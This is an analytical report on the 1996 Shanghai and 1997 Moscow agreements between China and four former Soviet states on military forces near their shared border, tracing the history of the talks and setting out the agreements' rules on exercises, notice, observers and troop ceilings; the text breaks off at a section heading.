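# China's 1996 and 1997 border military agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan

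## From the Sino-Soviet border conflict to talks between China and four neighbours

In 1996 and 1997 China concluded two agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan on the armed forces that each country keeps near China's border with the other four, which is more than 7,000 kilometres long. The five presidents signed the first in Shanghai on 26 April 1996 and the second in Moscow on 24 April 1997. The rules apply in the border zone, a strip 100 kilometres deep on each side of that border. The 1996 Shanghai Agreement sets out confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of large exercises, which make military activity more predictable or visible without necessarily reducing forces. The 1997 Moscow Agreement adds ceilings, which are limits on the number of people or weapons of each kind that a side may keep in the zone. It also provides for verification, in which each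 side uses data and inspections to check that the other keeps its commitments.

Wacker (2001), in *Die »Shanghaier Organisation für Zusammenarbeit«*, a study for the German research institute SWP, noted that China had a reputation for avoiding multilateral arrangements, especially on security, yet had bound itself here to joint control and inspection. At the Moscow signing, the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, called the second agreement the first treaty in the Asia-Pacific region on reducing military forces, the broadcaster RFE/RL (1997) reported. China has not accepted mutual inspection of its nuclear forces. Whether it might one day accept checks on artificial intelligence depends in part on what made the border agreements possible, beginning with a war scare.

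### The fighting of 1969 and the build-up around it

China and the Soviet Union became allies by treaty in 1950 and were open adversaries by the mid-1960s. They first quarrelled over ideology and leadership of the communist movement, but soon also over the border, which was set by tsarist-era treaties that the two governments interpreted differently. The Russian diplomat Vitaly Vorobyov recalls in a memoir article on the border talks (Vorobyov (2017), *Россия и Китай*, or "Russia and China") that negotiators met in Beijing in 1964 and provisionally agreed to run the line down the middle of the main shipping channel of the Amur and Ussuri rivers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to approve the result because a few islands near Khabarovsk remained in dispute. Vorobyov adds that some observers count the failure to complete this agreement among the causes of the border conflict that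 followed.

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops opened fire on Soviet border guards on Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an island in the Ussuri River. The attack killed 31 guards and wounded 14, according to CNA, an American research organisation. Chinese losses are not reliably known. A larger battle followed in mid-March, with regular army units and heavy weapons. Robinson (1972) concluded in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that the Chinese caused the first clash and the Soviets began the second.

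Over the next months Moscow combined offers of talks with hints of a nuclear strike. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been sounding out foreign governments about an attack on China. Beijing then agreed to negotiate, but its leaders were so unsure of Soviet intentions that in October they left the capital and put China's small nuclear force on full alert. CNA treats this as a rare case of nuclear threats driving a state to negotiate. The talks that opened in Beijing that month ran until 1978 and settled nothing, although for much of that time they were almost the only political channel between the two governments. Vorobyov writes that the subject of troops along the border first came up in these talks, when China accused Moscow of massing a million men.

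The build-up had begun four years before the shooting. In 1963 the Soviet Union kept about 13 divisions opposite China, probably fewer than half of them ready for combat; by the end of the decade it had 27 and the number was rising, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Buildup Against China*. The CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Relationship* (1973) estimated that Soviet tactical aircraft along the border grew from roughly 200 to 1,150, and that forces there took up 3 per cent of Soviet defence spending in 1965 and 7 per cent in 1972. MacHaffie (2020), in *Interstate Rivalries in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, puts the Soviet troop level during the Cold War at half a million.

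China responded late, and at first it moved troops away from the border. In 1967 and 1968 it moved six divisions, some 75,000 men, from the north-east into the interior to restore order during the Cultural Revolution. In late 1969 and early 1970, after the fighting, it shifted about 165,000 men from the south and east to north central China and stationed them on railway lines well back from the frontier. The number of Chinese fighter aircraft opposite the Soviet Union rose from fewer than 850 to about 1,600, but it grew more slowly than in the rest of the country.

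The reasons for Moscow's military build-up are still disputed. Vorobyov describes it as a purely defensive step that Chinese hostility forced on the Soviet leadership. The American analysts of 1973 found no increase in the Chinese threat on the border that could explain it, and pointed instead to the collapse of political relations and to worry about China's nuclear programme, which had produced its first test in October 1964. Both accounts agree that Soviet units had to be stationed near the border, because the habitable land in the Soviet Far East is a narrow band and the Trans-Siberian Railway runs through it close to the frontier. Chinese units had room to stay further back. This mattered later because a limit on forces within a fixed distance of the border would never affect both sides equally.

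### The three obstacles

Relations stayed frozen through the 1970s. When Chinese and Soviet deputy foreign ministers began regular consultations in October 1982, China named three obstacles to normal relations: Soviet support for Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, the mass of Soviet troops along the Chinese and Mongolian borders, and the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. The consultations went on for twelve rounds over nearly six years before Beijing saw enough progress to end them and prepare a summit, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *End the past and open up the future*.

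Most of the change came from Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Speaking in Vladivostok in July 1986, he promised to withdraw six regiments from Afghanistan by the end of the year and said that Moscow was considering cuts in Mongolia, where Western experts counted 75,000 Soviet troops (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan*). He also conceded that the river border "might pass along the main ship channel", which the same newspaper reported in *The World* (1986) as a crucial shift. Moscow had until then insisted that the border ran along the Chinese bank. The concession returned the two sides to roughly where their negotiators had stood in 1964.

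In May 1989 Gorbachev went to Beijing for the first Sino-Soviet summit in thirty years. His speech of 17 May, in Novosti Press Agency's *Visit of Mikhail Gorbachev* (1989), set out plans to cut 200,000 men in the eastern Soviet Union over two years, 120,000 of them in the Far East, with the loss of 12 army divisions and 11 air force regiments. Three full divisions and all air units were to leave Mongolia. He also offered to withdraw all forces except routine border guards from the frontier, on terms to be agreed with China. In the joint communiqué the two governments undertook to reduce their forces near the border to "a minimum level in line with normal and good-neighbourly relations". The 1997 Moscow Agreement repeated this wording almost unchanged.

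Scholars disagree about how much credit Gorbachev deserves. Wacker, borrowing a term from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, calls Gorbachev's concessions a "costly signal of reassurance", meaning a step so large that a government with hostile plans would be unlikely to take it. MacHaffie dates the turn earlier, to Leonid Brezhnev's overture in a speech at Tashkent and the contacts of the early 1980s, and argues that these made the later concessions easier. MacHaffie may well be right about relations as a whole, but on troops the timing supports Wacker. The two sides had been talking since 1982, yet by Vorobyov's account they began to discuss border forces concretely only in 1989, when Soviet units were already leaving.

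### The guiding principles of 1990

Formal talks on border forces opened in November 1989 and alternated between Moscow and Beijing. They had grown out of the negotiations on the border line. The two governments separated them because the subjects differed, but progress in one still depended on progress in the other. The border talks had already set a small precedent for military openness. At the Chinese delegation's suggestion, the two sides jointly photographed the borderland from the air, which required each to let the other's survey aircraft into its airspace. In both countries, only the defence ministries did such work at the time. Vorobyov calls the survey the first peaceful cooperation between the two defence establishments and says it went very well.

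A Soviet working chart from February 1990, *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990), records what still divided the delegations:

- *The depth of the zone.* China wanted a comparatively narrow strip, equal on both sides of the line, within about 200 kilometres. The Soviet side wanted the depth to follow from where the main opposing forces actually stood, which would have reached much further into China.
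- *What counts as a reduction.* Soviet negotiators wanted to be able to meet their obligations by withdrawing equipment from the zone. China wanted that clause out, presumably because a tank that has left by rail can return by rail.
- *Bases.* China wanted military facilities on the list of things to reduce, and the Soviet side did not.

The Soviet drafters proposed to get past the first point by referring to "comparable geographic zones", whose size the parties would set later. On the second, they suggested that equipment could be removed by destruction, dismantling, civilian conversion "or by other means". In a footnote for their own use, they explained that other means included withdrawal.

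Postponing the hard questions allowed the foreign ministers to sign an agreement in Moscow on 24 April 1990, during a visit by the Chinese premier, Li Peng. Its title refers to "guiding principles" for the mutual reduction of armed forces and confidence-building in the border area, and it left the figures to later talks. Both later agreements are based on it. The preamble of the 1996 Shanghai Agreement cites it by date, in the text that the five states' UN representatives circulated (Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues (1996), *Letter dated 13 May 1996*).

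The Soviet plan for the next stage shows how far apart the two sides still were on openness. In the *Internal Soviet Guide for Planned Sino-Soviet Border Security Negotiations in 1990* (1990), officials hoped to exchange data on the strength, location and weapons of forces across whole military districts, including China's Shenyang, Lanzhou and Beijing districts. They expected China to propose instead the zones of 100 to 200 kilometres that it had "repeatedly mentioned". They also wanted a treaty with several protocols. The Soviet negotiators Kireyev and Krivitsky (1991) reported in *Third Round of Soviet-Chinese Negotiations* that, a year later, the Chinese delegation asked for a single agreement covering everything and a political clause barring either side from using its border forces to attack the other.

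Comparing these papers with the final texts gives a fair idea of what each side obtained. The zone was set at 100 kilometres, the bottom of the Chinese range. The non-attack clause became Article 1 of the 1996 Shanghai Agreement. The 1997 Moscow Agreement, which has four protocols, kept the Soviet format. China had proposed a single general agreement, but the talks produced two.

### Four states on one side of the table

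When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, China had four negotiating partners instead of one. The eastern section of the border, from Mongolia to North Korea, stayed wholly Russian. The western section, from Mongolia to Afghanistan, was now divided into a short Russian stretch and the borders of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. All three new states wanted to continue the talks on the border line, so they and Russia formed a joint delegation, in which the four had equal standing and negotiated with China as one side. The talks on military forces followed the same model when they resumed in 1992. Diplomats called the format "4+1".

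The unity was partly procedural. Vorobyov explains that each member of the joint delegation conducted its own dialogue with China, while the Central Asians drew on Russian files and advice. This help mattered a good deal to them because they had been independent for only months, and alone they would have had to bargain with a neighbour many times their size over borders whose records were largely in Moscow. Wacker adds that they probably could not have found enough specialists of their own for the mapping, which took three years. She also rejects a claim, circulating when she wrote, that China had settled its Central Asian borders without consulting Russia.

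Five presidents signed the 1996 agreement, but its obligations run between two sides. The preamble defines the four former Soviet states as "the Joint Party", and the Joint Party and China as "the Parties". The rules therefore cover a Kazakh exercise near the Chinese border, but not one near the Russian border and far from China's. Either Party can end the agreement on six months' notice. Any single member of the Joint Party can also withdraw on the same notice, but the agreement stays in force as long as China and at least one of the four remain in it (Qin and colleagues). Wacker reads the 1997 Moscow Agreement as two-sided too, because its extension depends on the consent of "both sides", and so she classes both agreements as, strictly speaking, bilateral. The group became known as the Shanghai Five after the presidents' first summit in 1996, but it became a multilateral forum only later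 in the decade.

### Borders first, but not all of them

During the military talks, China was also settling the border line with each neighbour separately. Most of the dates below come from Wacker, and the last comes from Vorobyov.

| Date | Stretch of border | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 1991 | Eastern section, about 4,300 km | Agreement on almost the whole line, without three disputed river islands |
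| April 1994 | Kazakhstan, 1,700 km | Agreement, with supplements in 1997 and 1998 on the disputed remainder |
| September 1994 | Russian part of the western section, 56 km | Agreement; demarcation from 1998 |
| July 1996 | Kyrgyzstan, about 1,000 km | Agreement, with a supplement in 1999 |
| August 1999 | Tajikistan | Partial agreement, without the disputed Pamir area |
| 2004 | Islands near Khabarovsk | Supplementary agreement, which completed the Russian-Chinese line |

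Tajikistan did not settle its whole border with China during the 1990s, although Vorobyov writes that the Central Asian states closed all their border questions with China in that decade. China claimed a large part of the Pamir mountains in Tajikistan and at first delayed negotiations so as not to weaken the country's president during a civil war. The 1999 agreement still left the most difficult stretch unsettled.

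Throughout, the negotiators signed what was settled and left a gap for the rest. Vorobyov says the 1991 negotiators spoke of an agreement with a "window" or a "hole" in it. The military agreements could therefore be signed before the whole border was agreed. When the presidents signed in 1996, China had agreed on most of its border with Russia and Kazakhstan, had not yet signed a border agreement with Kyrgyzstan, and had reached none with Tajikistan. Russia and China had also concluded two bilateral military accords in 1994. The July accord was meant to prevent dangerous military activity such as accidental border crossings and radar jamming (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China Sign Accident Agreement*). In September they agreed not to use nuclear weapons first and to stop targeting them at each other.

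The 4+1 negotiators had hoped to have their own texts ready by 1994 as well, but they missed that date. According to Vorobyov, many details of monitoring were entirely new to both the Central Asian states and China. Troop cuts were even harder to negotiate. As late as the spring of 1996, the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, thought an early deal on the eastern section was unlikely, because China apparently wanted Russian units to move back more than 100 kilometres and he had nowhere to house them. By then the parties had decided to sign two documents instead of one, so the confidence-building measures could go ahead while they argued over troop numbers for another year.

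## The 1996 rules on exercises, troop movements and observers

The 1996 Shanghai Agreement limits the size of military exercises near the border, requires notice of the largest exercises and troop movements, and allows observers at some of them. The UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996) contains the agreement's sixteen articles in English. Only the Russian and Chinese originals are authentic, and the translations differ on a few important points.

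Article 1 is the non-attack clause that China had asked for in 1991. Neither side may use its forces in the border area to attack the other, or for any military activity that threatens the other and disturbs the peace there. Poole (1996) reported in *Peking agrees border treaty* that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, spoke more broadly at the signing of "concrete commitments to not use force or the threat of force". The preamble renounces force in general, and also unilateral military superiority. Article 1 covers only forces in the border area, so it does not apply to aircraft or missiles deep inside either country.

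### Limits on exercises

Article 4 first bans exercises "directed against the other Party". It doesn't define this phrase, and outsiders would struggle to apply a definition because the imagined enemy in an exercise is usually identified only in the planners' papers. The numerical limits are easier to apply. The table lists these limits and the thresholds for notice and observers. Each rule applies inside the border zone unless otherwise noted.

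| Article | Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exercise, eastern section | More than 40,000 people | Ban |
| 4 | Exercise, eastern section | More than 25,000 people | At most one a year |
| 4 | Exercise, western section | More than 4,000 people or 50 tanks | Ban |
| 4 | Live firing within 15 km of the border | More than one regiment | Ban |
| 4 | New units within 10 km of the border, except border troops | Any | Ban |
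| 5 | Exercise | More than 25,000 people | Notice 10 days ahead |
| 5 | Temporary entry of troops from outside the zone | 9,000 people or 250 tanks | Notice 10 days ahead |
| 5 | Call-up of reservists | 9,000 people | Notice 10 days ahead |
| 5 | Exercise inside or outside the zone | 9,000 people or 250 tanks | Voluntary notice |
| 6 | Exercise | 35,000 people | Compulsory invitation to observers |
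| 6 | Exercise | 25,000 people | Invitation on a reciprocal basis |
| 6 | Exercise inside or outside the zone | 13,000 people or 300 tanks | Voluntary invitation |
| 7 | Naval river vessels | More than four per side at one time | Ban |

The cap on the number of people in an exercise is ten times higher in the east than in the west, probably because the Soviet Union had left large forces in the Far East, whereas the Central Asian states, as Wacker notes, were still building their armies and relied partly on Russian units to guard their borders. The western cap also applies to China. It may have benefited Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan more than China, since none of the three could have matched a large Chinese exercise across the border.

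The words "separately or together" follow the western figures. They could refer to people and tanks, or to several states exercising jointly, and the translations are unclear on this. On either reading, an exercise breaks the rule if it involves more than 4,000 people or more than 50 tanks. Armoured personnel carriers do not count towards the 50, because the annex puts them in a separate category. The western rules also set no yearly limit, so a government could hold one 4,000-person exercise after another.

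The rules are tighter closer to the border. Within 15 kilometres, no more than one regiment may take part in live firing. A regiment in a Soviet-style army usually has one to three thousand soldiers. Within 10 kilometres, neither side may deploy new units other than border troops.

This last rule is better read as letting units already in the strip stay but barring others from joining them, because both English translations and the text in the ratification law of the Republic of Kazakhstan (1996) include the word "new". The French translation, UN General Assembly's *Lettre datée du 13 mai 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1996), lacks that word. It could therefore support the stronger rule that RFE/RL reported on the day of the signing, which called for military forces to withdraw from a band along the frontier and leave only border guards to patrol it.

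### Notice of exercises and troop movements

Under Article 5, a side must give written notice through diplomatic channels at least ten days before an exercise of more than 25,000 people in the border zone. The same deadline applies when at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks enter the zone temporarily from outside, and when a side calls up at least 9,000 reservists there. The notice must give:

- the total number of people, and the number of units of regiment size or larger;
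- the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft, helicopters, tactical missile launchers, and guns of 122 millimetres or more;
- the purpose, timetable and area of the activity, and the level of command.

Notice is voluntary for smaller exercises, starting at 9,000 people or 250 tanks. Russia could therefore hold an exercise with 24,000 people, about two divisions, in the Far East without notifying China, as long as fewer than 9,000 of them and fewer than 250 tanks came from outside the zone and it called up fewer than 9,000 reservists. Poole's report that neighbours "must inform each other about troop movements" is accurate only for large movements.

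The lower threshold for troops from outside affects the two sides differently. Russian units in the Far East had to be stationed near the border, while Chinese units, according to a 1997 Russian newspaper commentary cited by Wacker, were already outside the 100-kilometre zone. If that was right, a Chinese exercise near the border would usually begin with a movement into the zone and require notice once it involved 9,000 people, while Russian units already there could exercise without notice until they reached 25,000. But the rule is worded the same for both sides, and troops arriving from elsewhere are a stronger sign of a coming attack than troops already in place.

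Article 5 also requires a side to give "timely" notice if its military activity could harm the other side, or if it must move 9,000 troops or more in an emergency. The article does not set a deadline in hours or days.

### Observers

Article 6 requires a side to invite observers to any exercise in the zone that involves 35,000 people or more. From 25,000 people, the two sides invite each other's observers "on a reciprocal basis". The article does not define this phrase, but it presumably means that each side must invite observers only as long as the other does too. From 13,000 people or 300 tanks, invitations are voluntary as well as reciprocal.

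Because of the limits in Article 4, the unconditional duty applies to very few exercises. In the east it covers only those with between 35,000 people and the cap of 40,000, which may take place only once a year. In the west it never applies, because exercises there may not exceed 4,000 people.

The host must send the invitation at least 30 days before the exercise starts, so it gives the other side earlier warning than the notice does. The invitation includes the dates of the exercise, the programme and the travel arrangements. The invited side must reply at least ten days before its observers are due to arrive. If it does not, the host can assume that nobody is coming. Each side may send up to six observers. For a Chinese exercise, the four states of the Joint Party would have to share the six places.

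The observers pay for their travel, and the host pays for their stay. The host also draws up the programme and provides the means of observation, and observers must follow the host's rules on where they may go. They can form an impression of the exercise, but they have no right to approach a particular unit and count it.

### Two exercises under the rules

Suppose Russia plans an exercise for 30,000 people near Khabarovsk, inside the border zone, to begin on 1 September. The exercise may go ahead because it involves fewer than 40,000 people. Because it involves more than 25,000, it counts as the one large exercise Russia may hold in the eastern section that year. No more than one regiment may take part in live firing within 15 kilometres of the border.

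Russia must notify China of the exercise by 22 August. If 9,000 of the troops come from outside the zone and start to arrive on 20 August, Russia must give notice of their entry by 10 August. For an exercise of this size, Russia has to invite observers only if China has been inviting Russian observers to comparable exercises. In that case, Russia must send its invitation by 2 August, and China must reply by 22 August if it wants its observers there on the first day. With 5,000 more participants, Russia would have to invite observers even if China had not been inviting Russian ones.

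Suppose Kazakhstan plans an exercise with 3,500 people and 40 tanks, 50 kilometres from the Chinese border. Both numbers are below the western cap and far below every threshold for notice: 25,000 people for exercises, and 9,000 people or 250 tanks for both entry into the zone and voluntary notice. Kazakhstan would not have to notify China or invite observers, and it could repeat the exercise the following month.

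If Kazakhstan adds 600 people, the exercise becomes illegal without ever having required notice. The threshold for compulsory notice of exercises is more than six times the western cap, so no lawful exercise in the west can reach it. The duties to announce entries and call-ups still matter there, because Article 4 restricts exercises but not other movements. For example, China could lawfully send 9,000 troops into the western part of the zone to deal with unrest, but would have to inform the Joint Party.

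The western rules therefore limit exercises more tightly but give neighbours less information about them. A low cap protects against a large force gathering under cover of an exercise, but the neighbour has to check compliance by other means.

### River vessels and accidents

Rivers form most of the eastern section of the border, and Article 7 sets separate rules for naval combat vessels on them. They may enter the border zone only temporarily, to help after a natural disaster or to pass through without causing damage. Any other purpose requires prior agreement, with two exceptions for Russia. Its vessels may enter for repair, refitting or scrapping at yards in Khabarovsk, Blagoveshchensk and elsewhere, and for national holiday celebrations in those two cities. Both cities lie within the zone, so without the exceptions Russia would have needed Chinese consent to use its own shipyards there.

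No side may have more than four such vessels in the zone at once. Starting six months after the agreement took effect, each side has had to report visits in advance, giving the purpose, the dates, the type and hull number of each vessel, and the coordinates of its stay. The English UN text requires this "within a period of seven days", which could mean seven days after arrival. The French text and the Kazakh law make clear that notice is due seven days ahead, except in an emergency, when it need only be given before the vessel arrives. The agreement requires much less detail about a land exercise of 20,000 people.

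Article 8 covers accidents and extends to all five countries precautions like those Russia and China agreed in July 1994. Neither lasers nor the radio jamming that a side uses on its own control networks may injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. During live firing, troops must take care that bullets, shells and missiles do not land across the border. If an incident happens, the two sides must stop the activity, establish what happened and pay for the damage. They settle any remaining questions through consultations.

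Articles 10 to 12 concern everyday contact. Commanders in neighbouring military districts visit each other, and their forces may exchange experience in training and cooperate on supplies. Border troops meet at all levels, work together against illegal activity, and warn each other of floods, epidemics and animal diseases. They must not treat people who cross the border illegally inhumanely or roughly. These articles don't limit any forces, but they mean that officers on either side of the border may already know each other when something goes wrong.

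### What a government can do about a doubt

If a situation in the border area is unclear, or if one side doubts that the other is keeping the agreement, Article 9 provides a procedure:

1. The doubting side sends a request for information through diplomatic channels.
2. The other side must answer within seven days, or within two in an emergency.
3. If doubts remain, the first side may ask for a further explanation or propose a meeting, at a place that both agree on.
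4. The questioned side may, "at its own discretion", invite the other to visit the area. It sets the conditions, including the number of visitors, and pays the costs on its territory.

The only obligation with a deadline in Article 9 is the second step, in which the questioned side must answer within seven days. The article sets no date for a meeting and does not require the questioned side to attend one. The doubting side also cannot insist on a visit. A government could therefore comply with the letter of the article by replying on the seventh day that all was in order, even if the reply was false.

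The process is also slow for exercises. In the Khabarovsk example, China might receive notice on 22 August and ask a question the same day. Russia could answer as late as 29 August, three days before the start, and a second round of questions would probably continue after the exercise began. The two-day deadline for emergencies would help, but the article does not define an emergency or specify who may declare one.

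The procedure still has some value. A government that leaves a question unanswered breaches the agreement, and the other side can see this without an inspection. Evidence such as satellite pictures or a defector's account can later show that a specific answer was false, and governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have some reason to avoid that. These pressures work best when relations are already fairly good, as they were in 1996.

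### The European model and the parts left out

Several of the numbers match those in the *Vienna Document 1992* (1992), a set of military rules of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The CSCE's 48 participating states included Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, but not China. The *Vienna Document 1994 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1994), issued under the organisation's new name, OSCE, replaced the 1992 document on 1 January 1995. The table compares the 1992 rules with those that China accepted.

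| Subject | Vienna Document 1992 | 1996 Shanghai Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | Compulsory from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, 42 days ahead | Compulsory above 25,000 people, 10 days ahead; voluntary from 9,000 people or 250 tanks |
| Observers | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory from 35,000 people; voluntary from 13,000 people or 300 tanks |
| Exercises above 40,000 people | One per state every two years | Ban within the border zone |
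| Answer to a question | Within 48 hours | Within seven days, or two in an emergency |
| Visit to remove a doubt | At the host's discretion | At the host's discretion |
| Inspection because of a doubt | Host must accept, up to three a year | None |

The resemblance strongly suggests that the negotiators worked from the European text. They kept its thresholds of 9,000 people or 250 tanks and of 13,000 people or 300 tanks, but made them voluntary for exercises. The compulsory threshold of 25,000 is the one that European states adopted in their first such measures, in 1975, and even those required 21 days' notice. The limits on the size of exercises are stricter than in Europe. The CSCE's rules restrict only how often a state may hold exercises above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and have no equivalent of the cap of 4,000 people or 50 tanks on the western part of the border. But the 1996 limits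 apply only to a strip 100 kilometres deep, while the CSCE's rules cover the whole continent.

The largest omission from the 1996 Shanghai Agreement is compulsory inspection. Under the CSCE rules, a state that doubts another's compliance can demand to inspect an area. The other state must agree within 24 hours, and the inspectors may enter the country within 36 hours of the request and inspect the area for up to 48 hours, on the ground and from the air. A dispute over whether the reasons for the request are good enough does not delay the inspection. The host can keep inspectors out of restricted sites and need not accept more than one inspection a year from the same state. Article 9 of the Shanghai Agreement provides only for voluntary visits, closely following a separate CSCE provision that supplements compulsory inspections in Europe.

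In 1992 the Central Asian states had extended the CSCE rules to their whole territory, including the land next to China. In principle, Kazakhstan might therefore have had to admit German or American inspectors to an area near the Chinese border, even though it could turn away Chinese inspectors. The Russian Far East, by contrast, lay outside the CSCE's zone, so the new rules were the first of this kind to apply there.

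The 1996 Shanghai agreement is formally stronger than its model, the Vienna Document, because it is a treaty rather than a document that is only "politically binding". It took effect after all five states had completed their domestic procedures. Kazakhstan ratified it by law on 24 December 1996.

### Duration, withdrawal and what remains unchecked

Under Article 15, the agreement has no end date, and the two sides can amend it by mutual agreement. A government can leave on six months' notice without giving a reason. Only the duty to keep the exchanged data secret continues after termination. Under Article 14, the agreement does not affect earlier obligations to other states and is not directed against any third country.

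The agreement creates no permanent body to oversee it. Under Article 13, experts meet in the five capitals in turn to discuss how it is working, but only when both sides agree to a meeting. The agreement provides no court or arbitrator for disputes and no penalty for a breach, so the strongest response a dissatisfied side can make is to withdraw.

The rules do not cover some activity near the border. An exercise 110 kilometres from the line has no size limit and requires no notice, though the sides may announce it voluntarily. The agreement also does not define what counts as a single exercise. The CSCE counts troops under one operational command and has separate, lower thresholds for parachute and amphibious landings. Without such definitions, a government could present a 30,000-person exercise as two separate, simultaneous exercises of 15,000, avoiding both the notice and the yearly limit.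 The other side could ask about it under Article 9 and would receive an answer within a week.

Even the clear limits are hard to check. The two sides exchange figures every year on the forces they keep in the zone, but these do not show how many people took part in a particular exercise. Russia and China could watch large movements by satellite, but Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had no satellites of their own, and even with one it would be hard to tell 3,900 people from 4,500 in a mountain valley. Until the 1997 Moscow Agreement added inspections, a government that doubted its neighbour's answer had to rely on its own intelligence or that of a friendly government.

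## The 1997 limits on troops and weapons

The 1997 Moscow Agreement limits the people and weapons that each side may keep in the border zone year-round, whereas the 1996 rules deal mainly with exercises and movements. The Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) noted a day after the signing that few details were public, and Wacker still described the text as unpublished in 2001. The agreement, its four protocols and a confidential memorandum have since appeared online with the Kazakh ratification law. The English version, zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, is a machine translation that renders "side" as "story" or "conversation", but the numbers are legible and the subtotals add up.

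### The ceilings

Each side may have up to 130,400 people from its ground forces, air force and air defence aviation in the zone. Border troops have a separate ceiling.

| People, per side | Eastern section | Western section | Whole border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 104,400 | 11,000 | 115,400 |
| Air force | 14,100 | 0 | 14,100 |
| Air defence aviation | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| **Total without border troops** | **119,400** | **11,000** | **130,400** |
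| Border troops | 38,500 | 16,500 | 55,000 |

The agreement distinguishes between weapons in active units and weapons in storage. The lower figure for active units limits what a side could use at short notice, since a stored tank has no crew standing by. The whole storage allowance is in the east.

| Weapons, per side | East, active units | East, storage | East, total | West, active units | Whole border |
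|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 2,960 | 850 | 3,810 | 90 | 3,900 |
| Armoured vehicles | 4,300 | 1,370 | 5,670 | 220 | 5,890 |
| Artillery | 2,960 | 1,550 | 4,510 | 30 | 4,540 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 84 | 12 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 | 290 | 0 | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 0 | 434 | 0 | 434 |

Border troops may have another 820 armoured vehicles, 680 of them in the east, and another 80 helicopters, 70 of them in the east.

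The ceilings allow a large army in the east but not in the west. Excluding border troops, they allow about 28 people per kilometre of border in the east and fewer than four in the west. The western ceiling of 90 tanks is slightly below the number in a single Soviet-style tank regiment. The agreement does not divide the western ceilings among the members of the Joint Party, so Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have to agree among themselves how to share them.

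Each side may have 130,400 people in the zone, as Shen Guofang, then head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's information department, explained at the time, according to Our China Story (2025). Together the two sides may therefore have 260,800, or 370,800 with border troops. Some secondary accounts give these figures wrongly. Wacker, for example, presents 130,400 as the overall total for the zone, as though the two sides had to share it.

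Wacker and *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also put Russia's limit at 4,500 armoured vehicles. The ceiling is 5,890 for the whole Joint Party and 5,670 in the eastern section. The 4,500 figure is probably rounded from 4,520, the part of the total that may be in active units. FAS calls 3,810 tanks the "Russian quota", which is correct in effect because Russia is the only member of the Joint Party on the eastern section, but China has the same limit on its own side.

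### What counts towards them

The personnel ceilings cover people on active service, not reservists at home. Artillery includes guns, mortars and rocket launchers with a calibre of at least 122 millimetres. The threshold is 100 millimetres in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which has very similar categories and also separates active units from storage. Tactical missile launchers count if their missiles have a range of up to 500 kilometres. The ceiling for combat aircraft excludes basic trainers. It also excludes reconnaissance and electronic warfare planes, but each side must report their number, type and location.

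To prevent disputes over how equipment is classified, the protocol on reductions lists every model that each side had in the zone. The Joint Party's list of tanks runs from the light, amphibious PT-76 to the modern T-80. Its "combat helicopters" include the Mi-8 and the heavy Mi-6, which mostly carry troops and cargo, so the ceiling of 434 covers more than attack helicopters. The sides also exchange technical data and black-and-white photographs of each model, taken from three directions beside a scale marked every half metre. They must report any new model that enters the zone.

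A side may exceed its personnel ceiling while it replaces soldiers whose service is ending, either once a year by up to 35 per cent or twice a year by up to 30 per cent each time. No excess may last more than 90 days. The two options probably reflect the two armies' calendars, since Russia called up conscripts in spring and autumn and China only in winter. A side could have 176,040 people in the zone for three months under the first option, or 169,520 for about half of every year under the second. Many of the extra people would be recruits in training, who add little fighting strength. The side must still tell the other the size, reason and duration of the excess.

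Some weapons in the zone do not count at all:

- equipment in production, and equipment that a side uses only for research and development;
- equipment in transit, if it stays no more than 15 days;
- apparently, equipment that has left service and is awaiting disposal at declared places.

The first two exemptions matter more to Russia than to China. The outer edge of the zone passes through Arsenyev, a Russian town with a factory that built Mi-24 attack helicopters. Long stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railway lie inside the zone, so without the transit rule, tanks travelling by rail to Vladivostok would have counted towards the eastern ceiling on the way.

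### Forces outside the limits

The agreement does not limit strategic nuclear forces. According to Business Standard (1997), Russian experts told the news agency Interfax that it would not affect strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy. Wacker adds the missile units of Russia's air defence to this list. The air defence ceiling of 900 people covers only aviation, and anti-aircraft missiles are not among the six categories of weapons. Press reports at the time, including the Jamestown Foundation's, were therefore too broad in referring to limits on "anti-aircraft defenses".

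These omissions are large. A bomber or long-range missile can reach the other country from far outside the zone, so limiting where it is based would give the neighbour little protection. Counting such weapons would also have opened Russia's and China's nuclear forces to inspection, which neither government accepted in this agreement.

Article 3 bars the two sides from basing naval combat ships in the zone. This presumably means river vessels, which the 1996 Shanghai Agreement already allowed there only for temporary visits. Vladivostok, the headquarters of Russia's Pacific Fleet, lies inside the zone, and Russia is very unlikely to have agreed to give up its main Pacific base while its experts were telling reporters that the navy was unaffected.

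### Where the 100 kilometres run

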